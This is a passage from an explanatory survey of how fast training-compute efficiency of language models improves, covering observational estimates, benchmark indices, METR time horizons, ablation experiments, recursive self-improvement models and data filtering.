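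Aaron Scher applied the method to language models from 2023 to 2025 in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The institute, known as MIRI, is a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher used Epoch AI's compute estimates and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. He drew a separate line for each of twelve index levels, and the slopes ranged from 2.1× to about 30,000× a year.

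People cite three different numbers from this work. The 60× in the title is a weighted average of the slopes on a logarithmic scale, rounded up from 57×, and Scher chose the weights by judgement. The median slope is 16×. After considering other evidence, Scher expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. The 60× is the least robust of the three because one level, an index score of 45, has a slope of 30,000×. Without that level, the weighted average would be about 25×.

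A critic objected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 were driving the result. Meta and xAI had used a great deal of compute to reach that performance, so when a more efficient developer catches up, the line falls steeply even if algorithms have improved little. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic accepted that they were not the main cause, but still thought that such a wide spread of slopes showed that the method was unreliable. Their forecasts for the next year were closer, with the critic's implying a 13-fold fall in the compute needed to match one of DeepSeek's models and Scher's a 20-fold fall.

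Record-setting models that use compute inefficiently can distort estimates of algorithmic progress, even though they did not determine the result here. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models would imply that the compute needed to reach a given performance falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, each year.

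Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about a tenth of the training compute, which fits a rate of 60× a year reasonably well. But the newer model writes much longer answers and costs more to run on the same tests, so extra compute at inference offsets some of the saving in training.

Scher calls this kind of progress "catch-up", to distinguish it from progress at the frontier. Catch-up is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model, and developers can speed it up by training on that model's outputs. The rate of catch-up affects how quickly a dangerous capability spreads. Estimating how much the best model would improve on a fixed compute budget requires the frontier rate, which may be slower.

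### Measuring capability over many years

Both methods need a measure of capability that works for weak and strong models. Loss on Wikipedia text works for both, but it doesn't capture anything that post-training adds. Any single benchmark is useful for too short a time, because early models all score near zero and later ones near the maximum.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the previous section used to compare frontier models, gets around this by joining benchmarks together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give every model m a capability C and every benchmark b a difficulty D, and predict the score as

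$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common if other models link their benchmarks. Examiners use a similar technique to compare students who took different exams. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and the index now covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

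The scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 at medium effort to 150. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores, and a model at 150 is not "15% better" than one at 130. A single number also hides specialisation. Claude models, for example, did better on a software benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on one that involved images.

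METR's time horizon uses a more concrete unit, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it to track AI agents. Testers estimate this time for each task, then fit a curve to a model's successes and failures to find the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the model may take much less time.

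The original version showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the updated version, which METR released in January 2026, it has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The measurements are less reliable for long tasks, because METR (2026) had actual human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the others.

The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and Denain's team predicted the logarithm of a model's time horizon from its capability score with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. But both measures draw on similar kinds of task, which makes their agreement less reassuring. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that people design new benchmarks around what current models can and cannot do, so an apparent acceleration in both measures in 2024 could partly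 come from a change in the tests.

### Estimates from the newer measures

The index gives a simpler version of the statistical method. Ho and Denain's team assumed that

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b$$

where F is training compute, k is the capability gained from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from families of models that Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes. They then calculated b for other models and measured how fast it rose at the frontier.

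Across three Llama families, k averaged 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same yearly improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), so the estimate of algorithmic progress is about 6× a year.

The estimate depends heavily on k, which was derived from only twelve models. The value from Llama 2 implies progress of 4× a year, while the value from Llama 3.1 implies 20×. Extra compute helped the Llama 3.1 models less, so the calculation attributes more of the improvement over the years to better methods. Including the uncertainty within each model family widens the range to between 1× and 50× a year. The team could not explain why Llama 3.1 differed and trusted its value less than the others. Their formula also assumes that efficiency gains are equally large at every scale of compute, which the experiments in the next section call into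 question.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did a similar calculation with the time horizon. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, doubling the training compute lengthened the horizon by about 37%, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.454. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3× a year, and training compute would have to grow about 14× a year to produce that growth alone. It actually grew about 4.5× a year, so better methods have to account for the remaining 3×. Using METR's data on individual models, the team itself estimated the contribution of better methods at 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9× to 37×.

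That calculation used the older, slower trend. Putting a doubling time of 131 days into the same formula, with the same compute growth, gives about 16× a year. Methods may have begun to improve faster once developers learned to train reasoning models, or the exponent, which came from two families of older models, may no longer apply. The formula cannot show which explanation is right.

| Estimate | Models | Measure | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
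|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | MMLU-Pro | about 3.5× | not calculated |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | Time horizon | 3.5× | 1.9–37× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Recent frontier models | Index of 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI (median slope) | 2023–2025 | Index of 10 benchmarks | 16× | 2.1–30,000× across levels |

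### Hidden compute and targeted benchmarks

The higher estimates come from recent models and broad collections of benchmarks. They are higher partly because they include some of the gains from post-training, whereas Ho's 2024 estimate deliberately covers only pre-training. But using recent models also introduces new errors into the estimates.

Developers rarely disclose how much compute they use for post-training, so most of the compute figures cover only pre-training. This hardly mattered when post-training took 1% of the total. But if a new model matches an old one with a tenth of the pre-training compute, and its developer used as much again for reinforcement learning, the true saving is a factor of 5, not 10. Scher judged that post-training took less than 10% of pre-training compute for the vast majority of the models in the analysis, but noted that Grok 4 was an exception. The error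 will be larger for later models.

Many closed models have no reliable compute figure, so Scher's analysis excludes them. For example, OpenAI's o1 might have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. If so, including it would have made the line for that level start lower and fall less steeply. But excluding efficient closed models can also hide real progress, so the direction of the overall error is unclear.

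Benchmarks also distort these estimates, because developers train their models for the tests that customers and journalists look at, and some test questions leak into the training data. Scher's index includes tasks in which a model uses tools as an agent, which almost nobody was training models to do in 2023. Older models therefore score lower on it than they would have if their developers had trained them for such tasks. Some of the difference between old and new models is real progress, since using tools is a valuable skill. But if a new model has mainly learned the test, its efficiency gain will not carry over to other work.

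### Best guesses in 2026

In February 2026 Anson Ho, the lead author of both the 2024 paper and the Rosetta Stone paper, reviewed these estimates in Epoch AI's newsletter. Ho's best guess was that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and said that the estimate might change from day to day.

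The evidence for at least several-fold progress a year is stronger than the evidence for 10× in particular. Estimates from methods with different weaknesses all show fast progress, as does a simple comparison of two OpenAI models. The open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU. Ho estimated a gain of 2× to 5× a year from how scores rise with compute in other GPT models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei can see data that outsiders cannot, but he gave none to support his guess.

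Ho also gave a reason to be suspicious of 10× a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model should be about a million times as efficient, but their designs do not seem different enough for that. Better data could explain part of the gap, as could methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run.

A later estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), is much lower at 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. The lower figure reflects the paper's choice and weighting of four sources, not a slowdown in progress during the year. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on the falling price of running models, because the paper is about how much work AI researchers could do on a fixed stock of chips. The rest is split equally between Ho's 2024 estimate, the computer vision estimate,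 and an experimental result that counts only gains that do not depend on scale. The experimental result is just 1.1× a year, which pulls the average down. The paper leaves out Scher's estimate and the one from the Rosetta Stone paper.

Tadepalli needed the rate of efficiency progress to judge whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate without more chips or people. This happened in 49% of simulations that drew each uncertain input from a plausible range. It never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happened in 85% of the fastest fifth. Knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together.

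## Experiments on where efficiency gains come from

Fitting formulas to past models gives a rate of algorithmic progress, but it doesn't identify the inventions behind it. To look for them, researchers can retrain a model with an old component in place of a new one and measure how much more compute it needs to perform as well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports such experiments on language-model inventions from 2012 to 2023, the period for which Ho's team had estimated a 22,000-fold efficiency gain. Most of the changes helped only a little. The large gains came from two changes that help more as training runs get bigger, so much of the apparent progress may come from using those two at larger scale rather than from a steady flow of new ideas.

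### Swapping out single components

The team started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny even by 2019 standards. They swapped one component at a time, retuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

| Newer choice | Older or simpler choice | Efficiency gain |
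|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the signal before each layer | Rescaling it after each layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW, an algorithm for adjusting parameters | SGD, a simpler one | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a cheaper way to rescale | Layer normalisation | 1.09× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05× |

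Researchers usually assume that efficiency gains from separate changes multiply. To test this, the team reversed four kinds of change at once and built what they call a Retro Transformer, close to the original 2017 design. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Compared with an LSTM, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times.

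The likely reason is that the parts of a design suit one another. Gundlach and colleagues compare replacing one part to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. Replacing single parts therefore exaggerates each part's contribution to progress. The size of the discrepancy is less certain, because curves fitted to many runs give the 1.33× figure, while comparing individual training runs gives 2.7×, which is much closer to the prediction.

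### A gap that widens with compute

The 7.9× advantage over the LSTM holds only at one loss. To see how it changes with scale, the team trained transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 million to 20.5 million on the same web text. They subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model could avoid, and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute C:

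$$L_{\text{transformer}} - 1.9 = 86.2\,C^{-0.093} \qquad L_{\text{LSTM}} - 1.9 = 39.7\,C^{-0.067}$$

The transformer has the larger exponent, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Setting the two formulas equal shows that this ratio grows as the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies the ratio by about 2.4.

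The smaller changes, by contrast, had little effect on the scaling exponent. The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's, and switching between SGD and AdamW also made little difference. These changes save roughly the same fraction of compute in a small run as in a larger one, at least over the range the team tested.

Better settings for the LSTMs might narrow their gap with transformers, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have hardly studied how to scale LSTMs. Similarly, researchers long thought SGD inherently worse than AdamW for training transformers, until later work nearly closed the gap with the right settings. However, the experiments may understate the gap between LSTMs and transformers, because the models processed only 128 tokens at a time and so could not show any advantage that transformers have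 on longer passages.

### The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla correction

The other scale-dependent change was Hoffmann's correction of Kaplan's rule, which allocated too much extra compute to larger models and too little to more training text. Later studies attributed Kaplan's error to small test models, a parameter count that omitted part of the network, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

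Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute Kaplan's rule wastes, without training any models. They assumed that Hoffmann's formula for the loss is correct, applied it to the model size and amount of text that Kaplan's rule prescribes, and calculated the least compute a well-balanced run would need to reach the same loss. With 1.3×10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives about 10 billion parameters and 208 billion tokens.

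At 10²⁰ FLOP, the two rules perform almost equally well, and correcting the balance reduces the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.2. At 1.3×10²² FLOP, the factor is 3.7. The mistake may have gone unnoticed because it wasted little compute until training runs became large, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

The calculation uses Hoffmann's original constants, which Besiroglu's team later corrected. With the corrected constants, the saving at 1.3×10²² FLOP falls from 3.7× to about 2.4×. The calculation also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022 and Hoffmann's afterwards, but for many models only the developer knows which rule, if any, was used.

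### Extrapolating to 2023

To compare these results with Ho's estimate, the team had to match compute budgets to dates. They used the trend for notable models, whose training compute grew 4.1× a year and reached 1.3×10²² FLOP in 2023. Extending the fitted curves to that budget gives a total gain of 3,360× over an LSTM.

| Source of the gain | Gain at the 2023 budget | Share on a logarithmic scale |
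|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer balanced by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Hoffmann's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes that do not depend on scale | 2.6× | 12% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88%. The 2.6× is roughly the 1.33× from the Retro Transformer experiment multiplied by 2× for mixtures of experts, which the team took from other studies. A gain of 3,360× over eleven years averages 2.1× a year, compared with 2.7× in Ho's preferred fit.

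The extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments. By the 6ND rule, the largest transformer run used about 2×10¹⁷ FLOP, so the transformer's curve has to hold over almost five more orders of magnitude to reach the 2023 budget. The LSTM's curve has to hold even further. If an LSTM needs about 1,300 times as much compute as a well-balanced transformer, matching a transformer trained on that budget would take about 1.7×10²⁵ FLOP, more than a hundred million times the team's largest LSTM run.

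Small errors in the exponents greatly change the result when extrapolated this far. When the team varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. That range includes Ho's 22,000×, so the apparent 6.5× shortfall between the two estimates may not reflect a real disagreement. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain across the whole range. Results at intermediate scale offer some reassurance, since the curves put the transformer's advantage at 77× for 2017 budgets, not far above an earlier study's estimate of 20× to 50× at around 10¹⁹ FLOP.

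Other works quote larger totals from earlier versions of the paper. Tadepalli cites 6,930×, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites 21,400× for a later end date. The version Tadepalli cites has the same scale-independent gain as the current one, 2.6×, so the revision mainly changed the estimate of the scale-dependent gains.

The total leaves out better data and better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) because the team considered the published estimates too uncertain. It also leaves out reinforcement learning and everything invented after 2023. Mixtures of experts may provide a larger gain than the paper's 2×. Forethought cites two studies, one that found a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP, with both gains growing with compute. Using 7× instead of 2× would raise the total to about 11,800× and increase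 the scale-dependent share, although few models had used these newer designs by 2023.

In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the February 2026 Epoch AI review that gave a best guess of 10× a year, Anson Ho largely accepts the criticism of the 2024 estimate. Ho agrees that scaling up a few inventions could produce much of the efficiency gain that researchers had attributed to a stream of new ones, but objects to the "heroic" extrapolation and notes that the slope might change at larger scales. Ho also points out that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent inventions cannot easily explain that, but Ho thinks better data probably can.

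### The rate depends on the starting point

If a new method's advantage grows with compute, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which old method is the reference. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained by the same method but with more compute than the last.

The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because the LSTMs fall further behind at each new scale. The same models are 2× as efficient as ordinary transformers without experts at every scale, so that comparison shows no annual growth. Both calculations are correct, so a researcher could keep measuring exponential progress over 2012 methods even if developers found nothing better than last year's.

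This also means that large and small developers have progressed at different rates. For someone training with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain from better algorithms could be as little as 20×, less than the 32× hardware gain from a decade of Moore's law. A company with a frontier budget could have gained thousands of times as much efficiency from the same published ideas.

It is less clear how far this problem distorts Ho's 2024 estimate. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* pointed out that the data include many transformers of different dates and sizes. If later ones were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the statistical fit should show no progress among them. This variation could in principle separate the effect of time from that of scale, but the two rose together so closely that the data can barely distinguish them, which is one reason the estimates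 are so uncertain.

### How much has improved since the transformer?

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes used these results in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026) to argue that the core learning algorithm has improved much less than people think. He grants that the transformer was a huge advance and that correcting Kaplan's balance mattered, but estimates that all other improvements to the algorithm since 2018 add up to an efficiency gain of less than 10×, or about 30% a year. This includes 2× to 3× for mixtures of experts, less than 1.5× for the other changes that Gundlach's team tested, and a guess of 2× for tricks they did not test.

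Byrnes puts other kinds of progress in separate categories:

- Methods that let models handle long texts matter a lot, but Byrnes found no good way to put a number on them.
- Engineering for particular chips and training set-ups saves money but has a ceiling, since a chip cannot spend more than 100% of its time on useful work.
- Better training data raises performance on benchmarks, and Byrnes regards its effect as important but hard to quantify.
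- Reinforcement learning, the ability to handle images, and tools change what a model can do in ways that Byrnes thinks do not reduce to efficiency.

One commenter rejected the last category, arguing that a small model with reinforcement learning can match a larger one without it, which is what a compute-equivalent gain measures. This is partly a dispute about labels, but it affects the total. The core algorithm could have improved 10× while the compute needed for a given benchmark score fell much faster.

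Another commenter listed 15 newer techniques, from Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, that Gundlach's team had not tested. One of them, an optimiser called Muon, may alone give an efficiency gain of about 2×. Gundlach replied that the paper covers only the period up to 2023. In response to the comments, Byrnes raised the estimate from 3–5× to 10×.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, gives a rough test of that number. Programmers compete to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The model size and text source stay the same, so records come from better methods. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) treated the starting program as equivalent to GPT-2's methods of 2019 and found that efficiency had improved by about 1.6× a year, or nearly 30-fold by 2026. Almost all of the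 saving came from needing fewer operations, while running the same operations faster contributed only 1.1×.

That is about three times the gain Byrnes allows. Some of the difference may come from tricks that work only in the speedrun, and its founder has noted that some of them are unlikely to work in larger models. Still, the speedrun's methods saved nearly as much in a model of 1.5 billion parameters. For 2019 to 2023, the original paper's experiments predict a gain of 2.85×, while the speedrun's average rate implies 6.8×. Gundlach concludes that the paper probably left out some inventions from those years.

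### Amodei's estimate and double counting

Byrnes also disputed Dario Amodei's guess that algorithmic progress now runs at about 4× a year. Amodei said frontier companies regularly find "compute multipliers", often small ones of about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×. He also cited a 2020 OpenAI paper that estimated 1.68× a year. At a constant 4× a year, seven years of work on transformers would have made training about 16,000 times as efficient, which Byrnes finds impossible to reconcile with the known inventions.

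Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains that other people would already count as growth in compute. Suppose a company's chips do useful computation at 60% of their peak speed. The company doubles the number of chips, but problems in connecting them reduce this to 40%, and its engineers then restore the 60%. The company now does twice as much useful computation as before. If it also credits the repair as a 1.5× algorithmic gain and multiplies the two, it overstates the increase as threefold.

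The same can happen with new hardware. When a chip can do arithmetic with less precise numbers, engineers have to adapt the training method before they can benefit from it. Amodei might call the saving algorithmic, while an outsider would attribute it to the chip's better performance per dollar.

A commenter collected published figures for large training runs from 2019 to 2025. The runs used between 30% and 55% of their chips' peak speed, with no clear upward trend. Engineers worked hard throughout those years, mostly to stop larger clusters from becoming less efficient. Their work is already reflected in the growth in compute it made possible, so counting it again as algorithmic progress would be a mistake.

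The main reply is that Amodei was estimating the current rate and said that progress had probably sped up since 2020. The companies now employ many more researchers, and AI may help them. Byrnes accepted the correction about wording but doubted that progress could have been much slower in 2020, when there should have been more easy improvements to find. Byrnes still reads Amodei as implying a gain of at least 3,000× over the seven years, even with some acceleration.

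Amodei's wording allows a milder explanation. He writes that new hardware has the same effect as better methods, and that the older estimate of 1.68× left out hardware and efficiency. If the 4× includes them, dividing it by Epoch AI's 1.49× a year for chip performance per dollar leaves about 2.7× for everything else, which equals Ho's 2024 estimate. Outsiders cannot tell whether this reading is right without a breakdown from Anthropic.

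### If compute stops growing

The origin of the gains matters most for predicting what would happen if developers could no longer train on more compute each year, whether because of electricity, money or regulation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* contrasts two simple models, in which C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

$$C = A \cdot T \qquad \text{or} \qquad C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

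In the first, better algorithms always help. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100, and doubling A to 20 raises it to 200. In the second, which is deliberately extreme, doubling A leaves capability at 100 because there is too little compute to use the better algorithms. If T also rises to 20, capability reaches 400. With compute T, capability can never exceed T², however good the algorithms become.

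According to the paper, Gundlach's results are conclusive evidence against the first model as a description of the past, but this doesn't make the second a good forecast. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because their runs kept getting larger. If compute stopped growing, they would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do. The past record is weak evidence of how many such algorithms exist, since the richest companies had little reason to search for them.

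Forethought gives another reason why the evidence is ambiguous about future progress. Past progress at a fixed level of compute was slower than the headline estimates, so future progress might be slow too. But each new scale of compute may make a different set of algorithms useful, and some sets may contain more improvements than others. Researchers who automate AI development with training runs of 10³² FLOP might find improvements that nobody could have detected at 10²⁷ FLOP.

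Forethought expects the benefit of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to depend strongly on scale, because a model learns from reward only if it sometimes succeeds, and small models may succeed too rarely to learn much. But nobody has measured the method's compute-equivalent gain at different scales, as Gundlach's team did for transformers.

A scale-dependent method is also hard to recognise early, because it may look only slightly better, or even worse, in a cheap experiment and show its value only in a run that few laboratories can afford. More compute therefore improves research directly by making the best ideas stand out. Forethought concludes that a cap on the size of training runs should hold back progress for longer than forecasts based on a steady 3× a year suggest. Trying to suppress new algorithms while letting training runs grow should work less well. For example, if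 nobody had invented the transformer until now, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly at current scales that someone would soon notice.

### Could AI research accelerate without more compute?

Some researchers expect AI systems to improve the algorithms behind their successors quickly enough for progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* roughly estimates what this would take. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about 3× a year. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by about 0.065 points. For this feedback loop to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least about 15%.

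The paper estimates the actual effect at 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, after the company's models had gained roughly 16 points since early 2025, and ln 4 divided by 16 is about 0.09. The reported productivity gain is probably too high, so the true figure is probably further below the threshold. But the effect of each point appears to be growing. The calculation also uses the first of the two models above, in which algorithms help equally at any scale. If their benefit depends on scale, acceleration on fixed training compute would be even harder.

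Tadepalli (October 2026) separates two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration. AI systems must take over research tasks fast enough that the tasks left to people don't limit overall progress. They must also produce more research per unit of compute, because a fixed number of chips would otherwise have to cover more and more tasks. For each condition, Tadepalli calculates a return, which must exceed 1. The return for taking over tasks is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

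The return for efficiency is much closer to the threshold. Efficiency grows at an exponential rate of 0.92 a year and research staff at 0.86, which gives a return of 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Efficiency had the weaker of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. This is why acceleration occurred in only 49% of them, and why the rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published estimates.

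Gundlach's experiments supplied the estimate of 1.1× a year that lowered Tadepalli's average. That estimate spreads the scale-independent gain of 2.6× over eleven years, which gives an exponential rate of 0.09. Leaving it out and keeping the relative weights of the other three estimates raises the return from 1.07 to about 1.26. Using it alone lowers the return to about 0.1, which is far too low for acceleration.

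Neither extreme is a good estimate. Tadepalli's model concerns the compute needed to *run* AI researchers, while the 0.09 comes from the compute needed to train small models and leaves out improvements in data. The model also omits the compute researchers need for experiments and for training new models. If the best new algorithms can be identified only in large runs, a fixed stock of chips could slow the search for them even if both of Tadepalli's conditions hold.

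## Better training data and distillation

The experiments comparing transformers with LSTMs used the same web text for every model, so they could not measure the effect of better text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Developers now start from a crawl of the web, discard most of it, and add text written by paid experts or by other models. If a model needs fewer tokens of this better text to reach a given score, it also needs less compute, just as it would with a better architecture.

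Observational studies count better training data as algorithmic progress, because data quality has no unit that would let them separate the two. How much of the gain from better data they pick up depends on how they measure performance. Ho's 2024 estimate used loss on fixed collections of text. Better training data lowers that loss only slightly, as Byrnes points out in the discussion below *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Studies that use benchmark scores pick up far more of the gain.

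### Filtering the web

Most training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers filter it with simple rules, trained classifiers, or both. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied several standard filters to a sample and recorded how much text remained.

| Filter | Share of text kept |
|---|---|
| Keep pages that contain common English words | 50.4% |
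| Drop pages with a lot of repetition | 45.3% |
| Keep pages that a classifier labels as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (the rules above and similar ones) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, then removal of duplicates and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

A language model can grade the examples used to train a quality classifier. To build FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of 1.3 trillion tokens, researchers had Llama 3 70B grade web pages for educational value, trained a classifier on the grades, and used it to select pages from a web crawl. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that keeping pages with a grade of 3 or higher gave the best average benchmark score. The filter raises the share of pages about education and history and lowers the share about business and entertainment.

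Better data can save a lot of training compute. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 280 billion filtered tokens, that scored five points higher on MMLU than Meta's Llama 2 of the same size, with a seventh of the training compute. MMLU scores ranged from 35% to 44% when only the classifier used to filter the data changed.

But the size of the saving depends on the test. *SmolLM2* (2025) compared models trained on 350 billion tokens from one of two text collections, FineWeb-Edu or DCLM. The FineWeb-Edu models did better on MMLU and other exam-like benchmarks, while the DCLM models, trained on more conversational text, did better on two tests of common sense.

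### Filtering helps less as compute grows

A developer with little compute can train on only a small part of the web and should pick the best text. With a lot of compute, the developer runs out of the best text and has to repeat it or include worse text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that the ideal share of text to keep from one collection grew as compute to the power 0.25, or about 1.8× for every tenfold increase, and reached 30% at 10²³ FLOP. In another collection, the share grew more slowly and reached 10%.

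Mohri's team tested whether any filter still helps once compute is plentiful. They trained models of different sizes on a sample of 670 million tokens and on five filtered versions of it, repeating the text for as long as that improved the model. Most of the filtered versions gave better results than the unfiltered text for a model with 15 million parameters, however long it trained. For models with 330 million or more, the unfiltered text eventually gave better results than all five. Larger models also learned something from pages whose words had been shuffled, presumably because a shuffled page still shows which words belong to the same topic.

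Larger samples needed more compute before the unfiltered text outperformed the filtered text. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is roughly a thousand times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra, a level that growth of 5× a year would reach in a little over four years. The largest sample in the experiments was 10 billion tokens, so the estimate extrapolates to 24,000 times as much data. I would not put much weight on the exact crossing point, but the direction agrees with the other study.

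The gain from filtering therefore shrinks with scale, unlike the transformer's advantage, which grows, so small experiments will tend to overstate how much filtering helps a frontier developer.

### Writing data to order

Filtering can only select from what people have already written. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes between more data of the same kind, data that shows the same skills at a higher standard, and data that covers skills the existing data lacks. Developers pay for the last two kinds. For example, OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. A web crawl may contain finished spreadsheets, but it rarely shows the steps an expert took to build one.

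Developers also use models to write training text. A model can rephrase a good page in several ways, so that the next model trains on the same facts without repeating identical text, or it can produce worked solutions to thousands of mathematics problems. The published training compute figure for the new model usually leaves out the compute used to generate this text.

Forethought expects such improvements to get harder. Filters, expert demonstrations and rewritten pages raise the average quality of the data towards that of the best human work. Beyond that level there is nothing to copy, and a model has to use compute to produce examples better than any it has seen. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it, partly because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. It also concedes that data in many areas is already close to the best human work, and that if progress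 there has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

### Is most algorithmic progress data progress?

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters should divide AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, and that data accounts for much of what they now credit to algorithms. The main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to a larger training dataset that matches the tested skills much more closely.

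The effect of better training data is hard to separate from the effect of scale, because models that differ only in their data are seldom available to compare. Millidge thinks a model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's kind of data would do much worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark, but probably nobody has trained one. Millidge compares improvements in data to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century, and to coaching a child for an exam from birth. Llama 2 may well contain more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark tests for that.

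Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell human-made training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, much of it apparently from AI laboratories. This spending shows that laboratories value the data, which is indirect evidence that it is useful, though they spend far more on compute.

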